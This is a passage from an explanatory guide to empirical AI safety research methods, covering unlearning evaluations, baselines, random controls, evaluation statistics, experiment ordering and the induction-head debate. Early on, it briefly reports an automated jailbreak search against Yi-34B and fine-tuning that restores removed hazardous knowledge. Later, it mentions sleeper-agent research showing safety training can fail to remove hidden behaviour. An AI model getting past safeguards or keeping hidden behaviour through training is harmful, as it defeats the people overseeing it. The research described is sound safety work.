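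The WMDP team tested several items on such a list. Unlearning did limited damage to the model's general abilities, although scores fell sharply in virology and computer security, the general subjects closest to the hazardous ones. Linear probes trained on the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that get past a model's defences succeeded against the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, but had not succeeded against the unlearned version after 2,500. The team ran this search on only one prompt from each of two subjects.

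The claim failed when the team trained an unlearned model on cybersecurity text and its cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that RMU doesn't protect models whose parameters are public, and wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". But the model could also have relearned the subject from the new text, so training it on unrelated text would be a sharper test. If the score still recovered, the knowledge must have been in the model all along.

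Writing down predictions guards against hindsight. Once a result is known, most people can explain why they should have expected it, and theorists are especially good at producing such explanations. Before the random-vector experiment, the researcher could have written: "If direction matters, the biology score will stay above 55%. If the score drops below 35%, I will abandon the novice explanation." A score of 45% would then be inconclusive and need more work, and the researcher couldn't count it as a success.

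Much early work has no claim to test, and that's fine. Problems start when a researcher confirms a hunch on the same data that suggested it. If each of 40 independent plots has a 5% chance of showing a striking pattern by luck, on average two will show one, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Testing the hunch on new prompts usually takes little effort.

### Fair baselines and useful ablations

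A new method has to beat a baseline, the simple or standard method people would otherwise use. Nanda gives the example of a steering vector, which should beat changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). Comparing the vector only with an unmodified model shows that it does something, which is a much weaker claim.

The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method. Researchers tend to spend weeks adjusting their own method, then run the competitor once with its default settings. Suppose two methods are equally good, and scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of two points. The best of 50 settings of one method will beat a single setting of the other by about 4.5 points on average. Choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting the score on another removes the part of this advantage due to luck, but not the part due to better settings.

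*The WMDP Benchmark* shows what a serious attempt at fairness looks like. It lists the settings tried for each of RMU's three competitors:

| Method | Settings tried | Biology score | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 63.7% | 58.1% |
| LLMU | 36 combinations | 59.5% | 44.7% |
| SCRUB | 18 combinations, plus a few shorter runs | 43.8% | 51.2% |
| SSD | 36 combinations | 50.2% | 40.7% |
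| RMU | Each layer from the third up, three training lengths, other settings | 31.2% | 57.1% |

RMU may have had the widest search, but the gaps are much too large for that to be the main reason it won. A more serious concern is whether the baselines suited the task. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and the paper acknowledges that SCRUB performs poorly when most of the examples to be forgotten are unavailable, as they were here. Equal tuning can't fix this mismatch, so it helps to state what each baseline was designed for.

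Ablations test which parts of a winning method are necessary. The team could simplify RMU further because it worked well enough when they computed the loss at a single layer and updated only three. They had also collected biology and cybersecurity texts to teach the model what to keep, but ordinary Wikipedia articles worked better. Removing parts one at a time can be misleading, however. If either of two parts is enough to produce the result, removing each in turn changes nothing, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters unless they also try removing both together.

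### Convincing explanations of random networks

Interpretability illusions are findings that seem to reveal something about a model but have another source. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several interpretability methods, including probing, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing the fish pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

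A recent example involves sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a concept, such as legal language. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with randomised parameters. They had another language model describe when each direction was active, and scored each description by how well it predicted that direction's activity on other text. The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, especially for larger models.

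The scoring method was partly informative, since scores fell to about chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input with fresh random noise. A likely explanation is that a random network still preserves information about which word it received, and the noise removes that information. A direction that is active on a single word is easy to describe, even though the description reveals nothing the model learned. Consistent with this, directions in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, and those in random models did not.

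Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed either its directions or the patterns that activate them at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The constrained autoencoders came close to normal ones on four standard measures:

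| Measure | Fully trained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of describing each direction | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting properties of the text | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is strong evidence against relying on the four measures, but weaker evidence that autoencoders learn nothing. The loosest constraint required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet that constraint and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

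Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Judged by variance alone, all four would have seemed equally successful.

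A random control is useful only if it randomises the right thing:

| What to randomise | Rival explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| The labels | The classifier is flexible enough to fit anything. |
| A steering vector's direction, at the same length | Any push of that size would have the effect. |
| The model's parameters | The result comes from the text or the architecture, not from training. |
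| The choice of examples to show | The researcher picked the flattering ones. |

In the truth-probe project, for instance, the wording of the sentences might be enough to predict the labels, so shuffling the labels would not show whether the model had learned anything about truth. Running the same probe on a randomised copy of the model would test whether it had.

### Selected examples and lucky runs

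Interpretability papers often show a few striking examples. Korznikov and colleagues mainly used Gemma-2-2B, and an autoencoder for that model can have 73,728 directions. If only one in a hundred looked meaningful by chance, researchers could still choose from more than 700. Selected examples help explain what a finding means, but readers also need random examples to judge how common it is.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen directions for each autoencoder and printed a random sample in an appendix. For each direction, they showed the texts that activated it most strongly. This is normal practice, but a direction may look much less coherent on texts that activate it weakly, so it would be good to add a sample of texts that activate it moderately. The number of directions matters too, because if 20 randomly chosen ones all look meaningful, the share of all directions that don't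 could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

A single random seed can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a new method scores 71, 74 and 72 with three seeds, and the baseline scores 70, 73 and 69. Someone who ran each method once might have found a five-point gain (74 against 69) or a two-point loss (71 against 73). The averages differ by 1.7 points with a standard error of 1.5, so three seeds are not enough to tell which method is better.

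Korznikov and colleagues report most of their comparisons across sparsity levels from a single seed. They repeated the main comparison at one sparsity level with three seeds, except for the description scores, which come from a single run. This is reasonable because each autoencoder takes about 12 hours to train and their conclusion doesn't depend on whether 0.87 is really lower than 0.90. But so few seeds would be weak evidence that one design beats another by 0.03.

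### Error bars for an evaluation

Suppose a model answers 60% of 300 evaluation questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/300) = 0.028

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 percentage points, either way, so the model's accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be from 54.5% to 65.5%. With 1,000 questions, the margin falls to about 3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

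A second model scores 66% on the same 300 questions. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.028² + 0.027²), or 3.9 points. The six-point gap is then about 1.5 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 13.7 points. Many people would stop here and call the models indistinguishable.

But both models answered the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. The results might look like this:

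| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 168 | 12 |
| First model wrong | 30 | 90 |

The 258 questions on which the models agree can't show which is better. Of the other 42, only the second model answers 30 correctly, and only the first answers 12 correctly. If the models were equally good, each of these 42 would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √42, or 6.5. The actual difference is 18, about 2.8 standard deviations. This is McNemar's test, and an exact binomial calculation gives a p-value of 0.008. The paired confidence interval for the accuracy gap is about 1.8 to 10.2 percentage points.

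Pairing helps this much only because the models agree so often. If their successes were unrelated, only the second model would be right on about 79 questions, and only the first on about 61. The scores would still be 60% and 66%, but the difference would again be about 1.5 standard deviations. You can't calculate the paired result from two published percentages, which is a good reason to save and share each model's score on every question.

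Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons whenever two models take the same test. Miller, who works at Anthropic, also gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the gap to detect and *σ*² is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a question. The two constants give a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size *δ*. With the pattern of agreement in the table, detecting a six-point gap takes about 300 questions and a three-point gap about 1,200. If each model had answered a separate set of questions, detecting a six-point gap would take about 1,000 questions per model.

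Real leaderboards often rank models more finely than their data allow. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the same 5% and 80% standard to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small for the benchmark to resolve reliably. On another leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons failed to meet the standard. A paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one, a smaller reduction than in the example above but still useful.

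These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. If the 300 questions came from 60 passages with five questions each, and answers about the same passage had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would grow from 5.5 to 9.6 points. Miller found an even larger effect on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. In Kotawala's analysis, grouping the MMLU-Pro questions by subject raised the number of unresolved gaps from four to six.

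Asking each of 300 questions ten times reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness from the choice of questions, so the standard error should be calculated from the 300 per-question averages rather than the 3,000 answers. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer per question cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

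Small tests need different formulas. If a model gets 29 of 30 questions right, the usual formula gives an interval from 90% to 103%, which is impossible, and if it gets all 30 right, the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval gives 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30. Miller considers resampling methods such as the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary large tests. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 questions in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

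Comparing many versions at once produces false discoveries. In one of Arawjo's examples, a developer uses 30 questions to choose among eight models and five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs. If all 40 were equally good, testing every pair at a 5% threshold would still flag about 39 pairs as different. The developer can tighten the threshold, or choose the best combination on these questions and check it on new ones.

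### When another model does the marking

Adding questions reduces random error but doesn't correct a biased measurement. This matters when a language model marks the answers, as in the happiness exercise, because such judges can give higher scores to long or confident texts. Researchers usually check the judge against human ratings on a small sample, report good agreement, and then run their statistics on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows that this can produce highly significant but false findings, even when the judge has passed the usual agreement check. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect, probably because a very consistent judge adds little noise, so even a slight bias looks significant.

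Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Arawjo adapts to common tests, uses the human ratings to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of texts and rates the steered ones 0.5 points happier on average, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.62. People rate 50 of the same pairs, and the average difference they find is 0.4 points smaller than the judge's on those pairs. The corrected effect is 0.1. If the judge's error varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the corrected interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the effect is no longer clearly different from zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 human ratings, so having people rate another 50 pairs would narrow the interval far more than having the judge rate another 1,000.

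### What mathematicians and physicists bring to this

A newcomer who uses the statistics above will be ahead of much of the field. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. But pure mathematicians and theoretical physicists may never have analysed a dataset, so they may need a few days to learn when to use each test. Deriving a confidence interval is easier for them than noticing that five questions share a passage and so aren't independent.

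Mathematicians are good at checking whether a control does what its description suggests. For example, the entries of RMU's random vector are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so none are negative. In high dimensions, any two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about (1/4)/(1/3), or 0.75, while truly random directions would have a similarity near zero. RMU's random vectors therefore all point roughly the same way. The experiment still shows that RMU doesn't need a novice direction, but not that every direction works equally well. Drawing the entries from a normal distribution centred on zero would test that.

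Experimental physicists use controls and calibration, and they separate statistical error, which shrinks with more data, from systematic error, such as a judge's bias, which doesn't. Some have also done blind analyses, in which a team fixes its method before looking at the result. Theorists have usually read about these practices but haven't had to use them.

This training doesn't teach researchers which rival explanations to consider, because that depends on knowing how language models behave. A physicist can correctly calculate the significance of a steering effect but not think to compare it with the effect of a one-line instruction in the prompt. Physicists may also trust a very small p-value too much. In particle physics, a five-sigma result is hard to dismiss partly because the experimenters have spent years studying their detector. An evaluation with enough questions can reach five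 sigma within an hour, and the cause may be that one model writes longer answers.

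## Choosing the next experiment and keeping the loop short

A project usually has more experiments worth running than anyone has time for, so researchers have to choose which to run next. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (Steinhardt, 2018) describes a method for choosing, based on the principle "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate". Steinhardt, who works on both machine learning and mathematical problems, made little progress for over a year before adopting it. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes helped too.

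Steinhardt used to start with the easiest parts of a project. After finishing them, he would reach the hard part and find an obstacle that forced him to scrap the whole plan, including the finished work. Starting with the hardest part isn't quite right either, since a task can seem hard only because it takes a long time.

### Which step to do first

Suppose a project has two steps, both of which must succeed, and you learn whether a step works only when you finish it. Step A takes 20 days and fails 10% of the time. Step B takes 2 days and fails 50% of the time. The average cost depends on the order:

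- A first: 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 21.8 days
- B first: 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 days

The project has a 45% chance of success either way. Doing B first saves almost ten days on average, because half the time you never have to start A.

To get the general rule, let A take time *t*_A and fail with probability *q*_A, and likewise for B. Doing A first costs *t*_A + (1 − *q*_A)*t*_B on average, and doing B first costs *t*_B + (1 − *q*_B)*t*_A. Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first exactly when

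*q*_A / *t*_A > *q*_B / *t*_B

The step with the highest chance of failure per unit of time should come first. Here that is B, at 25% per day, compared with 0.5% per day for A.

If a project's steps fail independently, sorting them by *q*/*t* gives the best order. This removes Steinhardt's worry that a project with *K* steps would require comparing all *K*! orders, which is 3.6 million for ten steps. Sorting works because swapping two neighbouring steps leaves the expected time spent on every other step unchanged, so the two-step comparison settles each swap. Ünlüyurt (2025) lists the sorting rule as a known result in *Sequential testing problem*. When steps can fail for related reasons, finding the best order becomes NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Research steps often do fail for related reasons, so the rule is only a guide.

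The best order for tasks also depends on when failures become visible. Steinhardt's other calculation assumes that a step can fail at any moment, at a constant rate of ln(1/*p*)/*t*, where *p* is its chance of success and *t* is the time it takes. He compares a 30-minute task that succeeds 90% of the time with a four-hour task that succeeds 40% of the time. The short task should go first if failures appear only at the end, but the long one should if they can appear at any time. When failures appear only at the end, starting with the short task takes 246 minutes on average and starting with the long one takes 252, so the choice hardly matters, even though a theorist may want to work out which model is correct.

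Steinhardt admits that such probabilities are made up, and he sorts tasks into rough buckets. He is better at estimating how long tasks take, with an average error of about 30%, and thinks anyone can improve within a few weeks by writing down each estimate and then the actual time.

Miranda (2026) suggests a version without arithmetic, in which the researcher first tests the one assumption that would make the project fail if it were wrong, with as little effort as possible. This works well when one doubt matters much more than the others. It can go wrong if the assumption is almost certainly true and takes weeks to check, like step A.

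### Testing a step without finishing it

According to Steinhardt, de-risking each step before doing it properly saves even more time. Suppose preparing a dataset takes 10 days and fails 30% of the time, and training a model takes another 10 days and fails 40% of the time. The data has to come first, so the project takes 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 days on average.

Now add two checks that take a day each. The researcher reads through a small sample of the data, which catches two thirds of the data failures, and then trains a small model on the sample, which catches three quarters of the training failures. The average cost falls to

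1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.56 × 10 + 0.49 × 10 = 12.3 days

The checks take up to two days and save almost five on average.

Another way to reduce risk is to cheat on a component, which means temporarily replacing it with something easier. Suppose a researcher needs an automatic system to label thousands of news sentences true or false for a truth probe. They can first label 300 by hand, and if the probe fails even with hand-made labels, the labelling system isn't worth building. Steinhardt warns against cheating on whatever is most uncertain, so if the main doubt is whether automatic labelling can work at all, the researcher should test that instead.

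### From a chat window to reinforcement learning

Perez turned the principle into a fixed order of tests for getting a language model to do something. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* he advises skipping a step only for a very strong reason:

| Test | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Chatting with models | Send 10 to 100 messages to various models, and rewrite the instructions when you see mistakes. |
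| A few examples in the prompt | Add 1 to 10 ideal examples of the behaviour. |
| Many examples in the prompt | Find labelled data and include as much as will fit. |
| Best-of-N sampling | Generate N replies and keep the one that a classifier or scoring model rates highest. |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on examples of the behaviour. |
| Reinforcement learning | Train the model by trial and error to earn a reward. |

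Suppose a researcher wants a model to admit when it is unsure. If one paragraph of instructions achieves this in 19 of 20 chats, training may be unnecessary. If it doesn't, the researcher might try best-of-N sampling, generating 100 replies to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. The top-scoring replies may be long apologies with no information in them, which means the scoring is wrong. Reinforcement learning would have required more complicated code and taken much longer to reveal the same problem. Perez adds that best-of-N often achieves as much reward as reinforcement learning.

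In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give similar advice for interpretability, which his list isn't meant for. They start with prompting, steering, probing and reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and design a new method only when these have failed.

### Experiments that fit into a night

Perez recommends keeping any experiment you run often to about 16 hours at most. A run started at 6 p.m. then finishes by 10 the next morning, which leaves the day for reading the results, deciding what to try next and writing the code. A 30-hour run started at the same time ends at midnight the following day, so the researcher sees the result a day later. Over 20 working days, the 16-hour runs give about 20 results and the 30-hour runs about 10.

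Running more experiments at once only partly makes up for slow experiments. Nanda writes in *My Research Process* that researchers usually start a project confused and need one result before they know what to ask next. If a question takes 12 such steps, a bigger computing budget won't let a researcher finish them all in one night. He advises newcomers to consider, before running any experiment longer than 30 minutes, whether something faster would teach them as much.

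Researchers can often make an experiment much smaller. Suppose an evaluation has a 70-billion-parameter model write 800-token answers to 5,000 questions, and takes 16 hours. With 500 questions and 200-token answers, the model writes 40 times less text. Switching to an 8-billion-parameter model cuts the computation per token to roughly a ninth. Together these changes reduce the work about 350-fold, so the run takes about three minutes plus the time to load the model.

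Each way of shrinking an experiment can mislead:

| What to shrink | Typical change | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 70 billion parameters to 8 billion, or even 1 billion | The small model may lack an ability that the large one has. |
| The test set | 300 to 1,000 examples | Small effects disappear into the error bars, and the first 300 examples in a file may not be typical. |
| The outputs | A lower limit on tokens | The model may run out of space before it reaches its answer. |
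| The prompt | Fewer or shorter examples | The model may misunderstand the task. |
| The training data | A small sample | A failure may only mean that the model needed more examples. |

Perez considers 1,000 test examples fairly safe and wouldn't go below 300. A commenter on the workflow guide by Hughes and Perez recommends fine-tuning on at least 1,000 examples before giving up, and trying several learning rates. The commenter often gets a useful signal within minutes by training a 1-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

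A small experiment is usually more informative when it works than when it doesn't. If a steering vector makes an 8-billion-parameter model more honest on 300 questions, the idea is worth a larger test. If it has no effect, the model may have been too small, and the researcher should change the experiment's most doubtful shortcut before dropping the idea.

Some delays are purely engineering problems. If a script prepares text for two minutes and then crashes on its first training step, the researcher has to wait two minutes to test each fix. Saving the prepared text, or preparing only a little at a time, lets the script reach that step almost immediately.

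### When to give up on an approach

Nanda gives newcomers some time limits:

| Time without learning anything | What he advises |
|---|---|
| 2 hours, in a practice project of 1 to 5 days | Try another approach. After two or three dead ends, it's fine to choose another problem. |
| 5 hours, in a longer project | Probably try a different approach. |
| 2 days, in a longer project | Seriously consider working on something else. |

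Researchers can track how long they have gone without learning anything. A failed experiment that rules out an explanation restarts the count, but a day spent improving a plot doesn't, even if it feels productive. For larger projects, Nanda recommends sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each, the default is to move on unless the work seems truly promising.

The next idea may take only an afternoon to test, which makes these short limits more reasonable than they will seem to a mathematician, for whom two days without progress is normal. But Nanda also warns about switching costs, since someone who constantly changes direction never explores anything properly. He thinks some people need to be told to move on sooner and others to start something, and that most know which group they are in.

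### What makes this hard for theorists

Planning far ahead makes more sense in mathematics than in experiments. A lemma stays proved, so a mathematician can build on it years later. In an experimental project, a surprise in the first step often changes what the third should be. Nanda, a former pure mathematician, writes that he has struggled to act without knowing the right next step, and that he misses work grounded in "pure, universal truth". He now thinks there is no right answer to find, so he has to act on his best guess and revise it, which he considers a learnable skill.

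Making an experiment more general also adds runs, whereas proving a theorem for all groups may be no harder than proving it for one, and sometimes the general proof is simpler. Testing every combination of five models, four datasets and three prompts takes 60 runs, and if the idea is wrong, the first run might have been enough to show it. Before each experiment, Hughes and Perez ask themselves whether to begin with one model and one dataset, and whether they are changing too many things at once.

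Theorists often have good reason to read everything first, since a known theorem can make months of work pointless. In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez says he once spent a month reading and thinking before choosing a topic, later swung towards ignoring most of the literature, and now decides how much to read based on the topic. He would tell a collaborator to read more about attacks that fool image classifiers, because that work has a long and relevant history. In a newer area, if a day of reading showed that little of the earlier work applied, he would start running experiments.

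Theorists have one habit that fits Steinhardt's principle. Before spending a month on a proof, a good mathematician looks for a counterexample to the main lemma, tries a simple case or runs a simulation. Steinhardt recommends all three, and he also tries to rule out whole approaches instead of individual attempts. If a proof needs three interdependent steps with ten variants each, there are 1,000 combinations, and showing that no variant of the first step can work eliminates all of them.

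This is harder to do with language models. Steinhardt himself says that a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea. A commenter on Perez's tips doubts that experiments can falsify an abstract idea in deep learning at all, and prefers to try many distinct approaches quickly until one gives an insight that generalises. The disagreement matters most to theorists, who are tempted to keep looking for the reason an approach failed. A sensible compromise is to spend an hour looking, and longer only if the answer would rule out other things they plan to try.

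### Whether speed makes research worse

An obvious objection is that people who run many quick experiments will find many results that aren't real. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are right. A half-day test catches 80% of the right ones and also passes 10% of the wrong ones. A three-day test catches 90% and passes 5%. The average results would be:

| Strategy | Total time | Right ideas accepted | Wrong ideas accepted |
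|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test only | 50 days | 8 | 9 |
| Careful test only | 300 days | 9 | 4.5 |
| Quick test, then careful test of what passes | 101 days | 7.2 | 0.45 |

The objection is correct about someone who stops after the quick test, because they will believe more wrong ideas than right ones. Following up with a careful test gives by far the fewest errors and takes a third of the time careful testing alone would take, although it misses a few more good ideas. This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same buggy function or the same unusual prompts, the second adds much less.

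Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He still encourages quick and dirty experiments while exploring, followed by more careful and quantitative ones once there is a hypothesis to test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he recommends choosing a task with an objective measure of success as another safeguard. For instance, a researcher who claims to have found where a model represents the belief that it is being tested should be able to use the finding to change that belief.

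Getting feedback quickly is different from hurrying to publish. Hill and Stein studied more than 1,600 races between structural biologists to publish first (described in Kellogg Insight, 2025). The losers' papers got 21% fewer citations over five years but were only 2.6% less likely to be published, so scientists seem to fear being beaten more than they should. Perez tells junior researchers that being beaten to publication almost never happens in alignment research.

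A harder objection to answer is that speed favours shallow questions. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the slow attempt to understand neural networks fully. Gao compares running many small experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment adds a few bits of information to a confusing and possibly misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger can expose several false assumptions at once. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it had to train special models to do so.

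But Gao also wants good feedback loops, and he lists measures that show whether an explanation is improving. A five-year project can consist of experiments that each take an afternoon. He disagrees with Nanda mostly about which questions are worth years of work.

Large teams have recently been choosing questions whose answers would be useful sooner. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering models to more immediate safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so the team needs ways to inspect them now. This doesn't show that slower work would have failed.

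A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the most important breakthroughs are the hardest to justify in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) similarly complains that researchers who have a number to improve end up pursuing it at the expense of understanding. Nobody has run the comparison that would settle this, and it would take decades. It seems reasonable for the field to support some slow projects, but newcomers still have to learn to run experiments, and short projects give them far more practice.

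Perez, who strongly favours speed, describes a case where it wouldn't have helped. His colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about which kinds of dangerous model would be worth building for study. This helped lead to the sleeper agents project, which showed that standard safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour from a model. The team first had to decide what would be scientifically interesting to demonstrate. Perez says that this uncertainty wasn't empirical, so running experiments overnight wouldn't have resolved it.

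## Drawing conclusions from results that cannot be proved

An experiment never settles a claim as a proof does, because even a well-controlled one covers only some models, prompts and ways of measuring. Researchers become more confident as evidence of several kinds accumulates:

- Methods with different weaknesses give the same answer. If a probe and a steering experiment both pick out the same direction, a bug in the probe's code can't explain the agreement.
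- Somebody predicts a result before seeing it, and the prediction comes true.
- The result appears again in models of other sizes, or with other architectures and training data.
- People who would like to refute the claim try hard and fail.

Ten replications that share one flawed measurement provide little more evidence than a single result. This happened, in part, with one of the best-known claims in interpretability.

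### What induction heads explain

An attention head is one of the units that make up an attention layer. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to output the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed just when in-context learning improved sharply. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly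 reduced in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models. Crosbie and Shutova strengthened the case in 2024 by removing a small fraction of the strongest induction heads. This cut the benefit of examples in the prompt by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, according to Sabry and Belz (2025) in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*.

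Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, then compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both measures, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removed some heads that carried function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing induction heads still did a lot of harm.

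The two teams had also measured different things. Olsson and colleagues mostly measured how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on a task after ten examples. Researchers call both in-context learning, but except in the smallest models, induction heads mattered more for the first measure and function vector heads for the second. Much of the 2022 evidence relied on the first measure, so the different lines of evidence were less independent than they seemed.

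Yin and Steinhardt had seen many function vector heads start out as induction heads, so the weaker claim that models need to learn copying first was still possible. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-parameter model with a loss that excluded tokens it could predict by copying, 31.7% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly completed 13.3% of repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for a control model whose loss excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

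The fully trained model could still learn from examples. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples shared the right answer, it did better than the ordinary model (22.1% against 15.1%). These results count against the claim but don't disprove it, because the model still had a few weak induction heads and the main results come from one random seed.

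Other results are mixed. Sabry and Belz added repeated snippets to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. This increased induction-head activity but didn't consistently improve learning from examples. Removing the strongest induction heads did more damage than removing random ones, though their overlap with function vector heads might explain some of that difference. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found that models which copy or reuse their own layers depend more on induction heads than standard models do.

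The percentages below are guesses at how a careful reader might have responded to each result. Nobody has published such figures.

| After the work of | Induction heads copy repeated text | They do most of the learning from examples in large models |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, 2022 | 95% | 50% |
| Crosbie and Shutova, 2024 | 96% | 60% |
| Yin and Steinhardt, February 2025 | 96% | 15% |
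| Şahin and colleagues, November 2025 | 98% | 8% |
| Kapl and colleagues, October 2026 | 98% | 10% |

If a result is about eight times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the probability of the claim should fall from 60% to 15% by Bayes' rule.

Tests continue to support the modest claim in the first column, with some exceptions. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small models examined. Removing only the strongest head clearly impaired copying in three models but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 family. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes the evidence as causal for the small attention-only model and the mechanism as more complex in larger models.

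### When to stop

A researcher can stop testing a claim when no plausible result would change what they do next. Induction heads are easy to find, so someone who needed a known structure for trying out a new interpretability tool could have stopped in 2022. But a researcher who wanted to delete a model's induction heads so that it couldn't learn dangerous tasks from examples would have needed Yin and Steinhardt's control first.

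In *Physics of AI* (2026), the physicist Ziming Liu applies a looser criterion, counting himself successful when his predictions broadly match new experimental results. Sometimes the right trend is enough, and sometimes he wants the numbers to agree. Before forming a hypothesis, he changes the random seed, the model and the data to see which of them the effect depends on.

Researchers can also stop gathering evidence earlier by claiming less. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda suggests matching a claim's confidence to the strength of its evidence. A single solid example can establish the weakest kind of claim, that something happens in at least one case.

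Drawing on MATS's 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues report that experienced Iterators often navigate intuitively and act on findings without needing to formalise them. They make strong and varied predictions about how experiments will turn out, and they often change their minds. The safety teams at the largest companies especially wanted people who could run a whole series of experiments without formalising the intermediate results.

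Frequent predictions serve some of the purpose of formalisation, because a wrong one exposes a misunderstanding within a day, even if drawing conclusions without proof can look careless to a theorist. Writing predictions down also helps beginners learn how reliable their intuition is.

### Habits that get in the way

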